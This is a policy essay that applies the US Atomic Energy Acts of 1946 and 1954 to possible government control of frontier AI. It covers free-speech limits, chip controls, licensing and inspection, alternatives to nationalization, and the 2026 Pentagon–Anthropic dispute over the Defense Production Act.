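Mark and Scher think that if Congress created a restricted-data category for AI, the First Amendment would probably protect the algorithms used to train and run models but not the model weights. They start from *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, a 1990s case about a student who needed an export licence to publish an encryption program. The courts treated source code as speech because programmers write it partly for each other to read. The appeals court did not extend this to object code, which only a machine reads.

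Training algorithms resemble Bernstein's program, since engineers write them in a readable language and discuss them in papers and lectures. The weights are more like object code, since they are up to trillions of numbers produced by training, and nobody uses them one by one to explain an idea.

This distinction is sensible, but a court could reject it. The *Bernstein* ruling does not bind other courts, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech. Other judges have held that the same code can be both expressive and functional, but they have mostly upheld restrictions on code because of what it does, including rules on files for 3D-printed guns. A developer could argue that it publishes weights so that other researchers can study them. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025) carries a publisher's note that describes its analysis as a starting point.

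A ban on publishing AI research would face the hardest constitutional test. Courts presume that a prior restraint, an order forbidding publication in advance, is unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher read the case as requiring "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage to justify such an order. With the hydrogen bomb, the government could point to weapons it had already tested. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that AI had caused no comparable destruction, and they found no clear precedent for restraining speech because of a speculative risk, even a risk of extinction.

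The government now has more evidence to show a judge, such as the Firefox attacks. That evidence might be enough to stop the publication of a particular hacking method, but it would be weak support for classifying a general improvement in training, because the same improvement might help a model find flaws in software, translate novels and plan deliveries. Mark and Scher add that corporate research may get less protection than university research, because courts sometimes treat commercial speech as less important.

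The government would find it easier to stop an American company from releasing weights. Mark and Scher think courts would accept a system of prior approval if it had clear standards, quick decisions and a right of appeal, and if the government had to justify each refusal. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government forbid legal training for designated terrorist groups without proof that a group was about to attack the United States. But the best open-weight models of 2026 came from China, and American courts cannot order a Chinese developer such as Z.ai to withdraw one.

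Nationalization would help with secrecy in one respect, because a government that employed the researchers could make them sign secrecy agreements. The Supreme Court enforced such an agreement against a former CIA officer in *Snepp v. United States* (1980). The state could keep much of what OpenAI knows out of print this way without classifying anyone else's research, but the agreements would not bind a professor in Toronto or an engineer in Hangzhou who made the same discovery.

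### Whether control of chips could replace secrecy

A defender of an AI monopoly can accept all of this and reply that knowledge was never the main obstacle. Training a frontier model takes at least tens of thousands of specialised chips, in data centres that use as much electricity as a city and are visible in satellite photographs. Very few companies can make the chips. Nvidia designs most of the best ones, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest features. Mark and Scher suggest that chips may be "the fissile material of the future", with algorithms as the nuclear science.

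The best argument that a monopoly could last is that if the United States and its allies kept advanced chips from everyone else, rivals could read every paper and still be unable to train the largest models. American companies and agencies already have most of the world's known AI computing power. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. New chip factories are harder to hide and slower to build than uranium mines.

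Efficiency is the main difficulty. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of the computation used to train some well-known models, along with their scores on Epoch's capability index.

| Model | Country | Released | Training compute (trillion trillion operations) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | United States | March 2023 | 21 | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | United States | February 2025 | 33 | 142 |
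| DeepSeek-R1 (updated) | China | May 2025 | 4.0 | 142 |
| Grok 4 | United States | July 2025 | 500 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | United States | August 2025 | 66 | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | China | December 2025 | 4.2 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | China | January 2026 | 5.8 | 148 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 used about a fifth of GPT-4's training compute and scored 20 points higher. Kimi K2.5 came close to GPT-5's score with less than a tenth of the compute, and about matched Grok 4's with roughly one eighty-sixth. If in 2023 the United States had somehow capped everyone else's training compute below GPT-4's, the cap would have stopped none of the Chinese models in the table.

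These comparisons exaggerate the effect somewhat. Epoch AI labels its figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 as speculative, and Grok 4 was unusually expensive for its score. The estimates also leave out the experiments that developers run before the final training. If a Chinese model learned partly from the answers of American models, some of the computation behind it ran on American chips. The leading developers can also use the same efficient methods, and can get further with them because they have more chips. Control of compute can therefore help preserve a lead, but the level other developers can reach keeps rising.

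China also has ways around a chip shortage. Chessen and Martell list older chips in large numbers, more efficient use of advanced ones, and plentiful data. They add that China is expanding its electricity supply about five times as fast as the United States. It is also spending heavily on its own chip industry, much as the Soviet Union looked for its own uranium. Developing advanced chips should take longer than finding ore, although Groves's twenty-year estimate is a reason to distrust confident forecasts.

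Copied weights are a bigger problem for a monopoly than efficiency gains. A thief with a complete copy of a model's weights can skip training, whereas the Soviet Union still had to build a reactor after Fuchs's help. The weights fit on ordinary storage devices, and running a model for a few users takes a tiny fraction of the compute needed to train it. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched frontier models from a year or less earlier. Controlling chips would still limit how many copies a thief could run, which matters for serving a whole economy or running many automated researchers. It would do much less to stop a small group that needed only one copy to carry out an attack.

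Finally, the United States doesn't control the chip supply alone. It depends on Taiwan for manufacturing and on the Netherlands and Japan for chipmaking machinery, and owning OpenAI would not change that. The United States had a similar problem with uranium. In January 1948, less than eighteen months after Congress had cut off the exchange of nuclear information with Britain, American officials needed more ore from the Belgian Congo, and Britain had a claim to half of it. They got Britain's share for the next two years, and in return they agreed to resume some of the exchange. A government that wanted its allies to withhold chips and machinery from the rest of the world would probably have to offer them some access to its AI models.

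## Which provisions of the 1946 Act could apply to privately built AI

The United States can do little about AI developers in China or France, but most of the 1946 Act concerned people and companies at home. Some of its provisions work only if the state owns the plants or the material. Congress could copy others into a law on private AI companies without buying anything.

The table sorts the main provisions by whether they depend on state ownership. Applying any of them to AI would require a new statute, because the Act covered only atomic energy.

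| Provision | What it did in 1946 | Does it work only if the state owns the thing? | AI version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer of property, 9(a) | Moved the Army's plants and laboratories to the Commission | Yes | None, apart from the government's own computers |
| Exclusive ownership of plants, 4(c) | Made the Commission the only owner of production plants | Yes, so the state would have to buy first | Purchase of data centres or whole companies |
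| Title to material, 5(a) | Gave the Commission all fissionable material | Yes, so the state would have to pay | Purchase of model weights |
| Equipment licences, 4(e) | Required a licence to make or acquire production equipment | No | Licence to build a very large AI data centre |
| Source material licences, 5(b) | Required a licence to transfer uranium or thorium | No | Register of bulk sales of AI chips |
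| Use licences, 7(a) and 7(c) | Required a licence for industrial and commercial uses | No | Licence to release a frontier model |
| Report and 90-day wait, 7(b) | Gave Congress time to consider each new use | No | Report before AI takes on a new kind of task |
| Check on monopoly, 7(c) | Blocked licences that would keep out competitors | No | Review of exclusive deals between developers and cloud companies |
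| Staff checks, 10(b)(5) | Required FBI investigations of people with access to secrets | No | Vetting of people who can copy model weights |
| Inspection and records, 10(c) | Opened private nuclear work to inspectors | No | Logs of training runs and tests of unreleased models |
| Commission with military liaison, 2 | Put civilians in charge and kept the armed forces informed | No | A civilian AI commission |
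| Joint committee, 15 | Gave one committee of Congress oversight of the whole field | No | A joint committee on AI |

A law copying section 9(a) would transfer nothing from OpenAI or Anthropic, because that section transferred only what the United States already owned. The government could apply sections 4(c) and 5(a) to a private industry, but it would have to take companies' property and pay for it.

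The Act's rule that the government owns all fissionable material would be especially expensive to apply to AI. The compensation Congress promised in section 5(a) cost little because hardly anyone outside the government could make the material. If Congress claimed every future frontier model on the same terms, the government would have to buy a new one from each developer every few months.

### Licences for equipment, materials and uses

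Section 4(e) required a licence for equipment for producing fissionable material, including important parts designed specially for it. An AI equivalent would require a licence to build or expand a data centre large enough to train a frontier model. An agency could check the owner's security before construction started, and a site of that size would be hard to hide.

However, Congress exempted equipment for research and development in the United States, and it defined research and development broadly enough to include experimental production. The exemption was fairly safe in 1946 because section 4(c) separately gave the Commission ownership of any plant big enough to supply a bomb. Without state ownership, the same exemption would make an AI licensing law ineffective, because companies could reasonably describe almost every training run as research.

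Congress could limit the exemption by the size of the training run, but that is an unreliable guide to what a model can do. In 2023 President Joe Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 100 trillion trillion operations, a rule that President Trump cancelled in January 2025. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 was below that threshold. The European Union's threshold is a tenth as high and would cover GPT-5, but not DeepSeek-V3.2 or Kimi K2.5, which scored almost as well. A regulator could keep lowering the threshold, but it would then cover more ordinary companies.

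Section 5(b) is probably the easiest of these provisions to copy. The Commission licensed transfers of uranium and thorium but exempted quantities it considered unimportant, and it could not demand reports that would discourage people from prospecting for new deposits. A register of large chip sales could similarly exempt small buyers, and sellers already know who their big customers are. But the register would miss AI developers who rent chips in another country and use them over the internet, whereas a buyer of uranium had to take delivery. To cover rentals, Congress would also have to make cloud companies report their largest users.

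If Section 7 were adapted to AI, a developer would need a licence to release a frontier model. Under the 1946 Act, an applicant had to show that its work would serve a useful purpose in proportion to the fissionable material it consumed, and that it could meet the Commission's safety standards. Each licence ran for a fixed period, and the Commission could revoke it at any time. An AI developer might submit the results of its tests of the model's hacking and biological weapons skills, let outside experts repeat some of the tests, and receive a one-year licence.

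Licensing each model would fail because developers update models so often. A reactor runs for decades on much the same design, but developers change the instructions, tools and safeguards around a model every few weeks, and one such change can make an approved model more dangerous. An agency could instead license the company's testing and security procedures, which would keep up with updates better but rely more on the company's honesty. Revoking a license would also fail for an open-weight model, since nobody can recall the copies, so the agency would have to refuse permission before publication, when the developer's free-speech argument is strongest.

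One licence condition in the 1946 Act required licensees to give the Commission technical information so that as many others as possible could do similar work. This condition would be hard to apply to private AI companies. If an AI agency passed OpenAI's training methods to competitors, OpenAI could claim that the government had taken its trade secrets.

### The 90-day wait and the check on monopoly

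The ninety-day wait in section 7(b) could last much longer than ninety days, because a day counted only if neither House was in an adjournment of more than three days. Congress in the 1940s often went home in the summer and came back in January, so a report filed in early August could have held up a licence until the following April. Congress now often holds token sessions every three days during its breaks, so the days of those breaks would probably count toward the ninety, and the wait would then be close to three months.

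A three-month wait for every model would be crippling, because a leading model stays among the best for about that long. But section 7(b) applied to uses, and the AI version could too. The agency might have to report and wait before it licensed AI to run a power grid without human operators, or to do AI research without supervision. The wait would give Congress time to pass a law if it objected. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a system that let one House of Congress cancel an official's decision, but it accepted rules that only make officials report and wait.

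The uses of a general-purpose model are hard to list in advance. The Commission could foresee a nuclear power station years before it was built, but customers often discover what a model can do after its release, sometimes to the developer's surprise. A report to Congress might therefore describe something that thousands of people were already doing.

The check on monopoly in section 7(c) seems easier to transfer. The Commission had to refuse a licence, or attach conditions to it, if the licensed work might foster monopoly or keep new competitors out. It set the conditions in consultation with the Attorney General. An AI agency could, for example, make a developer give up an exclusive contract that kept rivals from using a cloud company's chips. But licensing tends to favour companies with large legal departments, and the agency would have to protect competition even though five developers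 are easier to watch than fifty.

### Inspectors and background checks

Section 10(c) let the Commission demand records of private nuclear research and of licensed work, and inspect both. The Commission had to make frequent inspections where research produced fissionable material. An AI version of this provision would require developers to log every large training run, report serious incidents, and let inspectors test models they were using internally but had not released.

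An inspector can measure the fuel going into and out of a reactor, but in a data centre can see only that the chips are busy, not what they are computing, because companies use the same chips to train models and answer customers' questions. To find out, the inspector would need software records that the company itself writes. People with the skills to read those records can earn very high salaries elsewhere. Congress anticipated a similar problem in section 12, which let the Commission ignore civil-service pay rules when it needed to.

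The Commission could also inspect its own plants at any time, whereas a private company has Fourth Amendment rights. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if the owner objects. The Court makes an exception for a few closely regulated trades, including firearms and mining, and AI might qualify after some years of licensing. Until then, surprise inspections would probably require the developer's consent or a warrant.

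Section 10(b)(5) made FBI checks a condition of both licenses and contracts. People whom the Army had already given access to restricted data could keep that access while the FBI investigated them. An AI law could let current employees keep their access in the same way, and could require checks only for people who can copy model weights or see the most sensitive training methods. Limiting the checks to those people would exclude far fewer foreign-born researchers than checking the whole staff.

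Officials can also use such checks to punish advice they dislike. In 1949 the Commission's General Advisory Committee, chaired by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, recommended against developing the hydrogen bomb, but Truman went ahead. American Heritage's *A Demonstration At Shippingport* traces the 1954 security investigation of Oppenheimer directly to that recommendation, and the Commission ended his access to secrets that June. Several AI researchers have said publicly that their own companies' work could kill everyone. An official who wanted them removed could call them security risks, and a private employer might not object for fear of losing its licence.

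### A civilian commission and a joint committee

In section 2, Congress gave the armed forces a Military Liaison Committee alongside the civilian Commission. The Commission had to consult this committee on anything the committee considered military. The committee could appeal the Commission's decisions to the Secretary of War or the Secretary of the Navy, either of whom could take the dispute to the president. Congress could set up a similar arrangement for an AI commission without the government owning any chips.

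The civilian Atomic Energy Commission had power over the military under the 1946 Act because the armed forces could get atomic weapons only through it. The Pentagon can buy AI directly from companies, so an AI commission would have little say over military uses unless Congress bound the armed forces by the commission's rules too, as it did in 1946.

The commissioners would also be less secure in their jobs. Under the 1946 Act, the president could remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The law gives the same protection to members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors today. But in June 2025 Trump dismissed one of them, Christopher Hanson, who said the president had given no cause.

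Section 15 created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine senators and nine representatives, and no more than five of each could belong to the same party. Every bill on atomic energy went to this committee, which could summon witnesses and hire its own experts. The Commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed". AI bills now go to many committees, so a single committee with technical staff would be a clear improvement.

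The Commission could keep Congress informed because it owned the plants and had full access to the work inside them, whereas an AI commission would know only what companies reported and inspectors found. The congressional committee created by the Act also came to promote the industry it oversaw. Its leaders pressed for more reactors throughout the 1950s, and critics thought it too close to the industry by the time Congress abolished it in 1977. The Commission had the same conflict because Congress told it both to promote atomic energy and to regulate it. Congress separated those jobs in 1974, and an AI law should probably do so from the start.

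### Private reactors in 1954 and private fuel in 1964

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* let private companies own reactors under licence, but the state still owned the enriched uranium inside them and the plutonium they made. Companies paid the Atomic Energy Commission for the use of the uranium, and the Commission paid them a "fair price" for producing the plutonium. President Dwight Eisenhower's administration had wanted to allow private ownership of this material too. In an August 1954 letter, summarised by the Eisenhower Foundation, the Budget Bureau listed Congress's refusal to do so among its concerns about the bill.

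Opponents of the 1954 Act objected that it would give away technology the public had paid to develop. Taxpayers had by then spent about $12 billion on atomic energy, according to American Heritage. Congress passed the bill after more than six months of argument and one of the longest filibusters in the Senate's history. Eisenhower answered in *Statement by the President* (1954) that private ownership would eventually relieve taxpayers of the enormous cost of commercial development. Private investors already bear most of that cost in AI, so if the government nationalized it, they would be the ones to object that their property was being given away.

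Under the new Act, a commercial licence could last up to forty years. The Commission could not give one to a company that it believed foreigners owned, controlled or dominated. It could issue licences only after finding that the type of reactor had "practical value". The Attorney General then had up to 90 days to advise whether each licence would harm competition. Licensees still had to hand over technical information, but the Commission could use it only for defence, security and public safety. This limit removed much of the risk that the 1946 Act had posed to trade secrets.

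The Commission could also license reactors for research and development, with as little regulation as safety and defence allowed. It never made the finding of practical value, so for sixteen years power companies built ordinary commercial reactors under research licences. These licences didn't require the Attorney General's advice, so the reactors also avoided antitrust review. Congress dropped the requirement for the finding in 1970. If an AI law had a lighter research track, companies would probably use it for commercial systems too, and sooner than the power companies did.

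The U.S. Congress's *Public Law 88-489* (1964) ended mandatory government ownership of nuclear material. Licensed companies could own their fuel, and after June 1973 the operators of power reactors could no longer lease it from the Atomic Energy Commission. From 1969 a company could bring its own uranium to the Commission's plants and pay for enrichment. The Commission kept its authority to regulate the material and gained the power to take it from its owners for just compensation. In *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, President Johnson (1964) said the ownership rule was "no longer appropriate for our growing civilian industry".

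The 1964 law is the closest thing to a test of whether these controls need state ownership. Congress gave up title to the material but kept the licences and inspections, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission still runs. The test is imperfect because the government still owned all the country's large enrichment plants, so private companies owned their fuel but depended on the state to enrich it.

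### Whether the Commission held back nuclear power

Critics say the 1946 Act's monopoly delayed civilian nuclear power. The Hill's *History shows that nationalizing AI will likely suffocate US innovation* cites this as a warning about AI, arguing that the Commission put weapons ahead of electricity that could have "reduced costs to consumers to near zero". The American Nuclear Society's *Eisenhower's Atomic Power for Peace* also describes a government and military "stranglehold" on nuclear materials, research and experienced people.

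A good deal of evidence suggests that American nuclear power was delayed. Fifteen years passed between the first reactor, in Chicago in December 1942, and the first large American nuclear power station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania. The Soviet Union had connected a small reactor to its electricity grid in 1954, and Britain opened a much larger station in 1956. In its first years the Commission did not break ground on any new type of high-power reactor, and the Joint Committee complained about this at the time. In 1953 the American nuclear programme was using about 2.5 per cent of the country's electricity to make weapons.

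Companies also said they wanted to build atomic power plants. In June 1950 Charles Thomas, the president of Monsanto, proposed that industry pay for them with its own capital, and other firms soon made similar offers. The 1946 Act made this illegal. Secrecy was another obstacle, since an engineer without clearance could hardly design a reactor. When the Commission asked a committee of businessmen why large companies would not spend their own money on atomic research, the committee largely blamed secrecy, according to Time. A member of the Commission's staff replied that industry was "drooling" to get the Commission's processes.

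But Britain and the Soviet Union both got there first with state programmes, so state ownership alone can't explain why the United States was slower. The US government's choices about how to use its monopoly mattered more. Holl, Anders and Buck write in their Department of Energy history, *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984* (1986), that almost all the US programme's resources went to defence between 1946 and 1952, and that uranium was too scarce for civilian power reactors. A private company would have faced the same shortage. Thomas also wanted his plants to make plutonium for the government, so his offer depended on a state customer.

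Nuclear electricity was not yet worth buying either. Ordinary power in the eastern states cost between 0.4 and 0.8 cents per kilowatt-hour, and people in the industry expected nuclear power to cost more. A wartime committee under the physicist Richard Tolman had already concluded that reactors built only for commercial power did not look economical.

Private companies were cautious even after 1954. The Commission offered to lend fuel and help with research costs if they would build and own demonstration reactors. Holl and colleagues report that the Commission received four proposals in the first round, two of which asked for government projects with some industrial participation. Manufacturers also demanded protection from lawsuits. In 1957 Congress agreed to cover up to $500 million of damage from an accident, beyond the available private insurance, and capped total liability. In 1960 the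 Commission was still planning for nuclear power to become competitive within about ten years, and only in parts of the country where other fuel was expensive.

The government built the first large nuclear station itself, at Shippingport, with a design that came from the Navy's work on submarines and aircraft carriers. It owned the reactor, which Westinghouse designed, and Duquesne Light supplied the site and the generator. Duquesne was interested partly because people in Pittsburgh were resisting a new coal-fired plant and the city was tightening its smoke rules.

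So the ban on private reactors delayed nuclear power by four years at most, from Thomas's offer to the 1954 Act. The first large privately financed station, at Dresden in Illinois, began running about five years later. If Congress had accepted the offer in 1950 and a private plant had taken equally long, it might have opened in about 1955, two years before Shippingport. That assumes the government would have spared the uranium, which is doubtful. A delay of a year or two matters, but much less than losing the nearly free electricity imagined in The Hill. Construction accounts for most of the cost of nuclear power, and private owners have never made it cheap.

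Delay matters less for AI than critics suggest, because AI is already in use. An AI monopoly on the terms of the 1946 Act would take working products away from hundreds of millions of people, whereas the original monopoly postponed an industry that did not yet exist. That loss is a stronger objection to following the 1946 pattern than any drawn from the history of nuclear power.

### Whether 1954 is the better model for AI

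The 1954 Act fits AI better than the 1946 Act, most obviously because it let private companies finance and own installations and sell what they produced. A similar AI law would leave shares, weights and data centres with their owners, so the government would not have to spend $2 trillion buying them. Investors would also know the rules before they put in more money. Section 108 of the 1954 Act let the government take control of licensed reactors, with compensation, if Congress declared a war or national emergency. AI licences could include a similar term, and a company that accepted it would find it hard to claim that a later emergency takeover was a surprise.

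The system also separated permission to build from permission to operate. An AI agency could likewise approve a training run first and the model's release later. But when labour unions challenged the construction permit for the Enrico Fermi reactor near Detroit in the 1950s, they argued that the Commission would find it hard to refuse an operating licence once the owners had spent so much. The Supreme Court ruled against the unions in 1961. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt. An AI agency would face the same pressure to approve a model after its developer had spent several hundred million dollars on it, with competitors a few months behind.

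The best argument against the 1954 model is that reactor licensing was easy to enforce partly because the state had already nationalized nearly everything else. The government owned the fuel for the first ten years and the enrichment plants for several decades, so a company that lost its licence could not keep its reactor running for long. An AI developer that lost its licence would still have its chips, weights and customers. The licensing agency would have to go to court to stop it, unless the government could also cut off its supply of chips.

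The Commission also wrote its licensing rules before there was a commercial industry, when it employed or supervised most of the country's nuclear engineers. An AI agency would start with few experts and an industry that changes its main products several times a year. This is a serious problem, but it would be worse under state ownership, since an agency that can't keep up with the companies well enough to regulate them would have a harder time running them.

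Congress never extended the 1954 licensing system to weapons. Section 92 of the 1954 Act kept the ban on making or possessing an atomic weapon without the Commission's authority, and the state owned even the laboratories that private contractors ran. If AI remains a general-purpose technology with some dangerous uses, licences like those of 1954 are the more sensible choice. But if a particular model could carry out a devastating attack largely by itself, the 1954 Act would be a precedent for keeping it out of private hands.

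## Alternatives to seizure: a new state project, partnerships, orders and equity stakes

A government could gain substantial control over frontier AI without taking a company from its owners. It could set up its own AI developer, form a partnership with the existing ones, order or press them to cooperate, or acquire some of their shares.

| Route | What the state gets | What it pays | What it still lacks |
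|---|---|---|---|
| New state project | Everything the project builds | All the chips, electricity and salaries | A leading model, at least for the first few years |
| Partnership | A share in the models and a say in how to protect them | Part of the cost | The power to act alone |
| Orders and pressure | Particular products, information or delays | The price of anything it orders | Ownership, and staff who want to help |
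| Minority stake | Part of the profits, some votes, occasionally a veto | The share price, or some favour in return | Control of most decisions |

In 2024, AI policy researchers called a gradual mixture of these measures "soft nationalization." They expected the government to add one power after another as its national security concerns grew, until it was unclear where regulation stopped and nationalization began. They distinguished owning AI from controlling it, and thought the government mainly wants control over a few uses, such as hacking and weapons design. Taking over the companies would meet enormous legal and political resistance and might add little to that control.

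These obstacles matter most to a government that is only moderately worried. If officials believed that AI far more capable than people was a year away, they might accept lawsuits and falling share prices.

### A state programme built from scratch

Congress could recreate the government's position in 1946 by funding a new AI developer from the start. The government would then own the weights, data centres and secrets, and would have no former owner to compensate.

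Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some kind of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). He thought the leading developers might agree, more or less voluntarily, to merge their work into a national effort, perhaps through a joint venture with the cloud companies or an arrangement like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing. People often cite his prediction as a forecast of nationalization, though he did not think the government would necessarily take over the companies. Later that year, a commission that advises Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

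President Trump's Genesis Mission is much more modest. In November 2025 he ordered the Energy Department to connect its supercomputers, scientific data and AI tools in one research platform, and to try to show within 270 days that it works on at least one scientific problem. The following month the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia. The government is contributing computers and data but still relies on private companies for the best models.

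Poneman rejects a simple Manhattan Project for AI but wants to use the institutions that survive from the original. The Energy Department has 17 national laboratories, which private companies and universities mostly run under contract, and it has almost eighty years' experience in keeping nuclear secrets. Its Idaho laboratory helps competing companies develop new reactors while keeping each company's designs from the others. A laboratory could do the same for AI developers, such as by testing their models. But this would help private developers rather than replace them, and the department works more slowly than they do. Poneman notes that it traditionally developed supercomputers in six-year cycles, whereas Nvidia and AMD had announced new AI chips every year.

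A more ambitious version would put all American AGI development into one government project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) takes no position on whether that would be wise, but suggests ways to make it less dangerous. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to approve or stop the training of a new model. Both the technical staff and the leadership could call an emergency pause, and employees could formally dissent through a representative who kept their names secret. A state monopoly would need safeguards like these because no outside company would know the technology well enough to warn Congress.

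### Whether a latecomer could catch up

xAI is the most encouraging example for a new state project. Elon Musk founded it in 2023, and about two years later its Grok 4 model scored almost as well as OpenAI's GPT-5. But Musk could hire from existing developers and pay people in shares, and Epoch AI roughly estimates that xAI used seven to eight times as much computation as OpenAI. Meta had similar advantages and still lagged behind in early 2026.

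The government has more money than Musk but can't spend it as quickly. Congress would have to approve the budget, officials would have to award the contracts, and many staff would have to wait for security clearances.

A state project could save time by starting with an open-weight model, since the best of these are only months behind the best closed ones. But the leading open-weight models of 2026 came from China, and an American weapons laboratory might reasonably worry about hidden flaws in them. The project could instead license the weights of an American model, but then it would depend on the company it was supposed to replace. After two or three years, a well-funded project could perhaps be within a year of the leaders. That might be enough for analysing classified documents, but it would not give the government a monopoly.

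The government could also slow down private AI companies. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president control the distribution of materials, services and facilities needed for national defence. If the president used it to direct most of the country's AI chips to a state project, private companies might no longer be able to train frontier models. Shareholders would still own the companies, but the result could look much like nationalization.

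Lawyers disagree about whether a president could do this, especially without support from Congress or the courts. It would also lose much of the advantage of starting fresh. The companies would sue over their ruined businesses. The gold mine owners lost a similar case in 1958, but the government could not count on winning this one.

### A partnership with companies and allies

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that the United States and its allies carry out frontier training runs jointly with private companies. Belfield expects the cost of training to lead them to work together. By 2030, a developer might be able to train a model with ten thousand times the computation used for GPT-4, but this would take tens of millions of advanced chips, about five gigawatts of electricity and hundreds of billions of dollars, which only the richest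 companies and states could afford.

Belfield argues that a joint project would be safer and more legitimate than one run by a technology company or a single country. Concentrating the work in a few well-guarded facilities would also help prevent theft. RAND, a research organisation, has defined five levels of security for model weights. Belfield writes that in 2024 no company had reached the third level, which should stop most criminal gangs and disloyal employees but not the best foreign spies.

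The partners would begin with a pilot project and invest more if it went well. They would then bring in the remaining frontier projects, and finally seek agreements with rival countries. The main inducement to join would be access to advanced chips, which so few companies make that governments could control who gets them. The partnership would be less voluntary than it sounds, because a developer that could not buy chips without joining would have little choice.

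The financial argument has weakened since 2024. Private investors have been willing to supply hundreds of billions of dollars, so the leading companies don't obviously need public partners. Belfield also says the plan is less compelling if better algorithms reduce the need for enormous training runs. Chinese developers have come close to the American leaders with far less computation, so a partnership could not stay ahead through size alone.

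Urenco, a European nuclear company, is a useful precedent. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed in 1970 to enrich uranium together. Today the British and Dutch governments own a third each, and two German energy companies own the rest. Urenco has lasted more than half a century and helped end American dominance of the enrichment market. But its security failed in the 1970s, when A. Q. Khan, who worked for a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan, which used them in its bomb programme.

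Such an arrangement would give the United States allied money and cooperation on chipmaking machinery, but it would have to share models that American companies now control alone. If the Dutch or Japanese government objected to a military use, the United States might have to give up that use or end the partnership. Britain and the Netherlands had less to lose in 1970, because neither had an enrichment industry that could compete with the American one.

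### What the Defense Production Act allows

The Defense Production Act is the main legal tool for ordering a company to help the government without taking it over. It lets the president make companies accept government orders and fill them before private ones, if the orders are necessary for national defence. Other provisions cover loans, incentives, voluntary agreements with industry and the collection of information.

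Presidents have interpreted national defence broadly when using the Defense Production Act. AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) lists past uses including gas and electricity for California, bottled water for Puerto Rico and infant formula. In October 2026 Trump used the Act to make federal money available for oil production and refining, according to Reuters' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*. Grabow objects in *The Defense Production Act* (2026) that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a way to subsidise industries they favour.

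Business Today's *Trump vs Anthropic* explains that the government must pay for what it orders, and that the Act doesn't normally let it seize a company or control every detail of a product's design. An AI developer would therefore keep its weights, its staff and its other customers. A president could probably make OpenAI serve the armed forces first during a shortage of computing power, but it is much less clear that a president could tell the company how to train its models.

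Joe Biden's 2023 order requiring companies to report large training runs relied on the Defense Production Act's information-gathering powers. Trump cancelled that order, but his administration later threatened to use the Act more aggressively.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the Pentagon to include "any lawful use" in all its AI contracts within 180 days. The directive conflicted with the Pentagon's existing contract with Anthropic, which barred the armed forces from using the company's model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. On 24 February Hegseth told Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to accept the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. If Amodei refused, the company could lose its contract, and the Pentagon might also invoke the Defense Production Act or label Anthropic a "supply chain risk".

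Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that whether the Defense Production Act would have worked depends on what the government was demanding. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the Defense Production Act* (2026) quotes the two main possibilities from that analysis. In one, the Pentagon wanted the existing Claude without the contract's limits. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the Act would have worked for that demand, probably depending on whether they saw it as an order for an existing product or for something Anthropic did not sell.

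The more extreme possibility was an order to retrain Claude without its safety restrictions. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at Vanderbilt University, told AP that no government had ever used the Act to make a company produce something the company considered unsafe. Retraining also might not have given the Pentagon what it wanted. Mondaq's *The Compulsion Paradox And The Pentagon-Anthropic Spat* explains that developers build safety into a model during training, so removing it would produce a different system whose behaviour in combat would be hard to predict.

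Anthropic did not give in, and the administration then apparently abandoned the idea of using the Act, according to Lawfare. Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk, with a six-month transition for the armed forces. The designation would let the Pentagon stop its contractors from using Claude in their military work, even if they had no dispute with Anthropic.

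Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March under two laws, and Anthropic challenged its use under each law in a separate court. In August a federal judge in California ruled against the designation made under a military procurement law. The judge found that the Pentagon was retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism and had not identified a credible threat, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*.

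On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) attributes the different result largely to the wording of the two laws. The procurement law concerns sabotage by an "adversary", whereas the 2018 Act covers interference by "any person". The majority therefore thought that a supplier could be a risk without hostile intent. They also held that the Pentagon had skipped a procedure the Act required, but that the mistake was harmless.

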